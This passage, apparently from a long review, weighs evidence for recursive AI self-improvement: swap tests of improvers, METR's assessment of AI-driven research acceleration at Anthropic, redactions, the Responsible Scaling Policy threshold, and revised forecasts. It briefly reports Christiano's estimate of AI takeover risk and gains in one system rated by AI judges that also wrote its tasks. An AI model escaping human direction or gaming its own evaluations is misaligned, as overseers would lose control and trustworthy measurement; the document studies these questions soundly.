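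Evidence for process claims is scarcer. Half of the 90 studies claimed that gains accumulate, and 27 of these 45 tested the system at several stages. Only 20 of the 90 ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results properly. Another 3 reported several runs without such tests. Most (66) reported a single run or didn't give the number, which makes it hard to tell a reliable method from a lucky one. The developers of MedForge-RSI, a system for detecting faked medical images, found that their best result from a single run often failed to recur.

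### Four swap tests

Even a reliable loop can have an improver that never gets better. Suppose a system scores 40 points and its original improver raises the score to 50. Several rounds later, the system scores 60, and its updated improver raises the score to 64 with the same budget. The gain has fallen from 10 points to 4, either because the improver has got worse or because the easy improvements are gone.

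| | System that scored 40 | System that scored 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Original improver | 50 | Not tried |
| Updated improver | Not tried | 64 |

In a swap test, the experimenter gives the updated improver an exact copy of the system that scored 40, which the original improver raised to 50. If the updated improver raises the copy to 55, it is 5 points better than the original on this system, even though gains fell during the run. If it raises the copy only to 50, the updates to the improver made no difference on this system.

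The copy has to be exact because two systems with the same score may not be equally easy to improve. Chen and colleagues prove that if each state of the system always comes with the same improver, repeating the original run any number of times cannot separate the effect of the improver from the effect of the system it works on.

Comparing the evolving improver with a frozen one measures something different, the benefit of letting the improver change. Suppose the system reaches 58 by the end of a full run with the original improver left unchanged, and 64 with the evolving one. The benefit over that run is 6 points. But the two improvers worked on different systems after the first round, so the 6 points don't measure how much better the later improver is.

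Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed that their improver had become better. Three of these made no comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of the other 23. Only four compared an earlier improver with a later one, using identical starting points and equal budgets. Three more used identical starting points but did not say that the budgets were equal. Seven compared an evolving improver with a frozen one, and nine made other comparisons, such as with a different method.

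The four swap tests gave mostly positive results:

| System | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | Seed and self-improved improvers on the same puzzles | Later improver better with GPT-4, not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI | Original and updated improvers on two copies of one system | Gain of 4.9 points with the original, 7.2 with the updated one |
| Sivia | Initial and learned updaters on the same skill | Learned updater better |
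| MASS | First and second generations of a model as optimisers of the same tasks | Second generation better |

MetaRSI gives the clearest evidence. It used equal budgets and kept the test data separate, and the updated improver achieved almost 50% more than the original. This meets the modest standard, at least for one step and one starting system. MASS is harder to interpret, because the same model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its gains were in ratings given by AI judges, one of which had also generated the practice tasks. On two benchmarks that check answers by running code, its scores fell slightly, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

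AIDE²'s inconclusive comparison was also a swap test. It is not among the four because AIDE²'s developers did not claim to have a better improver. Leaving out such studies may make swap tests look more successful than they are.

A recursive process also needs more than one successful step. STOP tested its improver after each of several rounds, and RSIFlow, one of the three studies without a stated budget match, gave the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 the same starting agent. Both runs were short, and to support a claim that the improver's gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many generations and show that its advantage keeps growing. Chen and colleagues did not count how many studies did this. The demanding standard is somewhat weaker, since it only requires that the improvements not shrink, but testing it also takes a long run.

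The audit has weaknesses. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and a person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements and agreed with the person in 174. Chen and colleagues then corrected the sample and revised their rules, but no person checked most of the other entries individually. In the corrected sample, 41% of studies used test tasks that had not been used in selection, compared with 64% of the studies outside it. The audit therefore probably makes the evidence for product claims look better than it is. The count of four swap tests is more dependable, because a person independently classified the comparisons in all 26 studies. But the number is small, and a 95% interval for the share runs from 6% to 34%.

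The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". To check for this, Chen and colleagues examined 20 well-known systems, only two of which had turned up in the search. Eight of the 20 were claimed to produce a better improver, and of those only STOP had a swap test with a matched budget. Of the 173 papers in the search, 106 were posted since the start of September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat the experiments. The audit covers only published work, so it may leave out the most advanced systems inside AI companies.

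## Measurements of AI's part in AI research

Self-improvement inside AI companies is mostly indirect, with researchers using the current models to help build the next ones. Outsiders cannot copy this improver to run a swap test on it, because it includes the company's staff and computers. The evidence therefore consists of cruder measures, such as how much work AI does, the gains employees report and how fast the models improve. Until November 2026, nearly all of this evidence came from the companies.

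### What the companies count

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure measures who wrote the code, but not who decided what it should do. If an engineer spends a day on a design and Claude then writes the program in a minute, Claude's share is 100%.

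Anthropic also found that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. The company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also said that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

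A September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development looked at research more directly than earlier measures had. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The estimate also depends on how much weight each task gets. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects but most progress comes from a few that people lead, the figure overstates Claude's contribution.

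Instead of measuring AI's share of its research, OpenAI set itself the milestone of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the milestone. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, so the agents can save a researcher time but can't replace one.

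Anthropic regularly asks each new model to make the same kind of training code run faster, and the results are more relevant to recursion than some of the company's better-known figures. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If each model had the same starting code and budget, this was a swap test, and the later model was much better at improving the code. This doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster, because a test exercise leaves more room for improvement than code that engineers have already worked on for years. The test also covers only one part of research, where a computer can measure success.

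Tom's Hardware notes that all these figures from Anthropic are self-reported and unaudited, and that the company published them days after filing to go public. The planned share sale gives Anthropic a reason to look advanced.

### From productive staff to faster progress

In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much Mythos Preview increased their output. The median estimate was fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was slightly lower. By October, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double the gain they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

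To answer, employees had to compare their work with work that never took place, and people are bad at such comparisons. METR (2026), reporting on its survey of technical workers, cites an early-2025 study in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. Surveys also tend to show larger gains than field experiments. The October figure came from informal polls on the company's Slack. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers.

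It is also unclear what "12 times as productive" means. If Claude takes five minutes to build a chart that would have taken an engineer a day, but the engineer would never have made it by hand, most of that day was not really saved. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition, under which a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping AI and giving it up for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the article, considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

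Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to calculate how much the eightfold increase in code raised researchers' output. He assumed that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, so that output rises with the square root of each, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is the easiest to doubt, since Anthropic itself does not trust the number of lines as a measure.

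Even a large gain for each researcher can mean a modest one for the company. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation of Greenblatt's in which

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

The table below assumes that research computing, the computing power used to test ideas, follows its earlier trend. The two main sources of better models are better software and more computing power for training, and AI assistance does not directly increase the second. For illustration, the last column also assumes that training computing used to supply half of all progress and still contributes the same amount per year.

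| Gain in effective labour | Speed of software progress | Speed of all progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| 12× | 3.9× | 2.5× |

So employees could be right about a twelvefold gain even if the models improve only two or three times as fast as before. But a smaller gain could also produce that pace if other inputs had grown, so someone had to measure the pace and the inputs directly.

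### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assessed the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

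METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and its team still disagreed about the evidence.

The main measurement behind this estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is equivalent to making about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

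Data on unreleased models affected this result. Anthropic had calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report published with the model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished training between July and October.

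The newer internal models continued the steeper trend, which is also evidence that progress had become faster rather than jumped once. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a single step up, with progress no faster than usual before and after it. A single step raises the average over a short period, but the effect fades as the period gets longer.

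Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that such a step might simply reflect Anthropic training the model with more computing power than the trend would predict. Later models could then fall back to a slower pace. The analysis found no reliable estimates of computing power to test this. METR had the internal figures and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. This is probably the most useful result of METR's access, since no outsider could have established it from published scores.

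### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate does not come from an experiment, which would have required Anthropic to run similar research teams with and without AI, or with older and newer models, and compare their progress.

Instead, METR combined several kinds of evidence. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, looked at other inputs such as staff, and asked whether the gains employees described were large enough to double the pace. It found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling. METR also thought other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown during the year. Much of the evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and METR says its researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to combine it.

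The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

Tadepalli argues that AI's share is smaller. He starts from the equation in which research needs both labour and computing power. If AI makes researchers more productive, each additional experiment becomes more worthwhile, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to expand research computing at the same rate. If both inputs double, the equation gives twice the progress, with labour accounting for 55% and computing for 45% (measured in logarithms, since the equation multiplies the two). Applying that division to METR's 80% reduces AI's share to about 44%. Tadepalli also puts it below half, and says that this does not depend on the exact equation.

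METR's finding about training computing doesn't resolve this objection, because computing for experiments is a different input. But Tadepalli infers the expansion from Anthropic's incentives, and the strength of his objection depends on how far any expansion exceeded the earlier trend. The two sides may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the computing power nor the productivity gain, and one could credit AI with the whole gain. Tadepalli's method is the right one for measuring *acceleration attributable to AI*, which excludes the effect of more computing power. He concludes that the lower share for AI favours regulations that restrict research computing.

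### What Anthropic redacted

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say which findings depended on that material.

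Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and called the information commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

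Both reasons are plausible, but they mean the public can examine only the argument from the index, which is the weaker part of the case, and has to trust METR on the rest. METR says that people must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it is no substitute for having a second team check the same data. thezvi suggests that the US Congress should ask for the full report.

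### Why the index may mislead

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable ways of analysing the scores, a wider range than the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. The choice of method therefore affects the estimate at least as much as the scatter in the data does.

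METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, an acceleration of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.6 times. A company catching up with its rivals can also improve unusually fast without any change in research generally.

Scores also depend on the choice of tests. Forecasting AI Futures points out that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would raise its score more than an independent set of tests would. Epoch AI studied an earlier acceleration across the industry, which coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration, but the fourth, based on a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools,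 did not. Epoch suggests that recent training had not focused on that kind of setting.

Most of the tasks in Anthropic's index have answers that are easy to verify, which makes them the easiest to train on, because a computer can reward the model for each correct answer. A model might therefore improve twice as fast on these tasks but much more slowly at choosing a research question or recognising a misleading result. METR acknowledges this, but says its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

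In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

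Two papers are a small sample, and people may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. The models were also older than the ones METR studied in October. Still, the agents failed at the kind of work where an index of verifiable tasks would be least likely to show a weakness. Their results also fit METR's findings at Anthropic that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, and that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

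### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

These measurements matter in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. When applying this threshold, Anthropic has asked whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and concluded that it did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Part of the case rested on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

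In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic stated that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were "saturating". Once models pass nearly all of a test, it can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. These findings are compatible with METR's figure of about 2, published six weeks later, because METR's figure describes the whole acceleration. Multiplying it by AI's estimated share gives about 1.7, which is above 1.5 and below 2. METR also had results from newer models, and it thought AI's share had been smaller at the start of the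 period, which makes a sustained doubling harder to establish.

The table applies the same calculation to the ends of METR's confidence interval and to the lower share that Tadepalli's argument suggests.

| Total acceleration | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 2.8× | 2.4× | 1.8× |

Only one of the six results is above 2, so AI has probably not doubled the pace by itself, though it may have. If the threshold applies to the total acceleration instead, Anthropic has about reached it.

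Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues', wrote that by her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic already appeared to have passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

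McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish a report in the coming weeks with its own analysis of the pace and of where the company stood against the policy. Whatever that analysis concludes, a threshold that depends on separating AI's contribution from everything else will be hard to apply, because the company would have to know how fast it would have progressed without AI. That becomes harder to estimate as fewer of its researchers work without AI.

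### The dispute over "self"

Some people would not call any of this self-improvement. The Indian Express defines RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without any human intervention. By that definition Anthropic has no RSI, since people direct the research and AI can't yet do the most important parts of it alone. Yang's objection in Der Spiegel, that AI is not good enough at judging its own results, also suggests that AI still needs people, and the rejected papers support that objection. Even thezvi, who finds METR's report alarming, treats full RSI as still to come.

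Lorica instead thinks the report makes it more pressing for anyone who wants to regulate the leading laboratories to define AI-driven self-improvement. A rule that applied only to fully autonomous systems would miss a company whose staff and models together had doubled their pace.

Yampolskiy withheld the word in 2015 because the scientists themselves remained unenhanced. That is harder to maintain about engineers who say they do several times as much work with AI, even if they exaggerate. The wider definition requires that each round of improvement add to the capacity for the next, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Later models were far better than earlier ones at speeding up training code, employees reported larger gains with each new model, and progress sped up. Whether the loop could sustain itself without more staff or chips is a separate question that depends on the returns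 to research.

Critics of the word are right that much still depends on people. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, and AI contributes 0.72 of that 1.9, then without AI's contribution the company would still progress at about 62% of its present speed. No one has made a comparable estimate for a laboratory with the models but no researchers, but METR's finding about the most important stages of training suggests that it would lose far more than 38% of its speed.

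## How forecasts have moved since 2015

Like the earlier surveys, the series AI Impacts began in 2016 focuses on human-level machine intelligence rather than RSI, but AI Impacts has repeated its survey. Almost all the questions in the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can track how researchers' expectations changed.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

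AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It separately asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the median answers.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
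| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives 2059 as the median forecast from the 2022 survey. The table instead follows Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which puts the 2023 median 13 years earlier than the 2022 median.

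Between 2016 and 2024, the median forecast date for "every task" moved 19 years earlier. Because eight years also passed, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. The date hardly changed until after the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between that survey and the next and is the obvious explanation, but the change in the median doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it.

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It excluded people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 replies. The results appeared in September 2026, but the respondents had answered before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

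For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement is possible, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

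### Tasks and occupations

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date in each row of the table should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 gap as an example of how strongly a question's framing affects the answers.

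AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. People asked about "every task" may judge in the abstract what machines could do, while people asked about "every occupation" may think of particular jobs, such as judge or nurse. A single job that seems hard to automate can push their forecast back by decades.

The wording of the question changed the median forecast more than eight years of progress in AI did. The median researcher always gave a date well before 2100 when asked about tasks, but when asked about occupations gave a date after 2100 in the first three surveys and just before 2100 in the fourth. Someone could therefore have used the first three surveys to argue either that human-level machines were more likely than not to arrive this century or that they weren't.

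AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion. In its version, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, roughly half the respondents gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. Opinion barely changed, even though the forecast date for human-level machines moved 14 years closer.

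In October 2026 the news site Cybernews ran a smaller survey that asked about RSI itself, polling 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought RSI already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% answered "never". Cybernews described RSI as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with less human involvement. That description doesn't require the new version to be better at making improvements, so some of the 26.2% may have meant weak self-improvement. With 103 respondents, sampling error alone is about eight or nine percentage points either way.

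### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Some forecasters now try to predict directly when AI research will be automated. The most closely watched are at the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. Even when it was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and other authors' medians were later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

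The AI Futures Project first pushed its dates back. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, had already claimed vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

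Then the dates moved earlier again. The group's main milestone at the time was the *automated coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that predicted later dates, observed that the *AI 2027* team had drifted towards its view during 2025 and "snapped back" in early 2026.

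In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they changed the method. They had relied on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes an engineer 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. They estimated how long this gain takes to double, then extended the trend until the gain reached the level they expected of an automated coder.

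The largest revision followed METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027.

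They combined several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
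| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extrapolation of productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because most of them use data from one company, much of it self-reported. The earliest date is also poorly supported. The group ran its model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given that outcome a probability below 4%. The remaining runs are therefore unusual ones from a model that had just made a large error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Also requiring that the speedup was only 1.2 times in May gave later dates.

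The figure of 1.7 is uncertain, and Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share would reduce it to about 1.4. The surprise is still informative because in December the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated, and AI then helped more than the group expected.

### Company forecasts and slower views

People inside AI companies also give early dates. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, tried to make the prediction testable, and judged it unlikely to come true.

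According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was about a 30% chance of an AI building its successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. This is close to the definition of direct RSI. His figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the first date, there is about a 43% chance (0.30/0.70) that it will happen by the second.

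OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff and investors. OpenAI itself judged that it had reached the earlier "research intern" milestone, so outsiders would need a way to check the next claim. A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others was more cautious. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it described some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could do research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

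The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gives much later dates. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, reports a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with a good forecasting record. The survey counts a system as AGI only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

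Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying the medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the experts' 50% date would be even later without that assumption.

The panel also answers an unusual kind of question, predicting what its members will later agree on rather than the event itself. A comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a correction made for this reason. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The institute had originally presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario. But an expert certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

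In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. About 1,800 or 1,900 people contributed to each. These forecasts and the institute's all predate METR's report.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Forecaster's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Their field benefits from high expectations |
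| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 | The same |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI: better than 90th-percentile professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Varied; the institute's product is forecasts |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", then the first general AI system | August 2028, then October 2032 | Scores for accuracy |
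| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Sells AI and seeks investment |
| Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026 | AI does months-long research projects | Mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations | Mixed; includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic |
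| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Campaign for a pause or slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |

Forecasts with short timelines can serve opposite interests. Marcus called scenarios such as *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for companies trying to raise money, while its writers use the same short timelines to argue that those companies should stop. Such interests are a reason to check the evidence, but they don't show whether a forecast is too early or too late.

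Much of the spread in the table comes from forecasts being about different events. AI research is one occupation, and AI might take it over long before it can do everyone else's work, so someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and full automation of every occupation in 2060 without contradiction. Lifland and colleagues expect the two events to be much closer together because they think automated researchers would quickly build AI that can do the rest. This is the intelligence-explosion argument, and the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys were split on it.

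### Who revised after METR's report

Besides the AI Futures Project, the most prominent forecaster to revise his estimates was Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training language models on human feedback. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that he now describes an AI takeover within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This forecast is about loss of control, but it depends on his view that very rapid progress is coming soon.

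Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI trends, also revised his forecast. In spring 2026, he wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. He estimated that productivity at Anthropic had grown by a factor of about 1.6 rather than the reported four, which would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He expected something like AGI in three to four years on existing trends, or one to two if progress accelerated. After METR's report, he extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

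Others changed their minds less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He thought many people were correcting for not having believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own progress. This is partly fair, since the companies had published most of the figures, but METR's report gave outsiders a better reason to believe them because METR had seen internal data.

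Ramez Naam, who had already argued that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself, still disagreed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He thinks benchmarks overstate progress because they favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

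Naam's data come from real work, which makes them more relevant than benchmark scores to whether AI can replace researchers. But they include little or nothing from Anthropic, the company where METR measured the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also sees a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated the gap at a factor of two or three and did not think it was growing rapidly, whereas Naam thinks it widens every month. If Naam is right, extrapolating from benchmarks will give dates that are too early by a growing margin.

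### How short-range forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* made predictions for 2025 that were specific enough to check. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75%.

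Results varied widely around the average. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI progress, pointed out that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. The AI companies' revenue was at 80%, but according to a reply on the same page, it later rose above the prediction.

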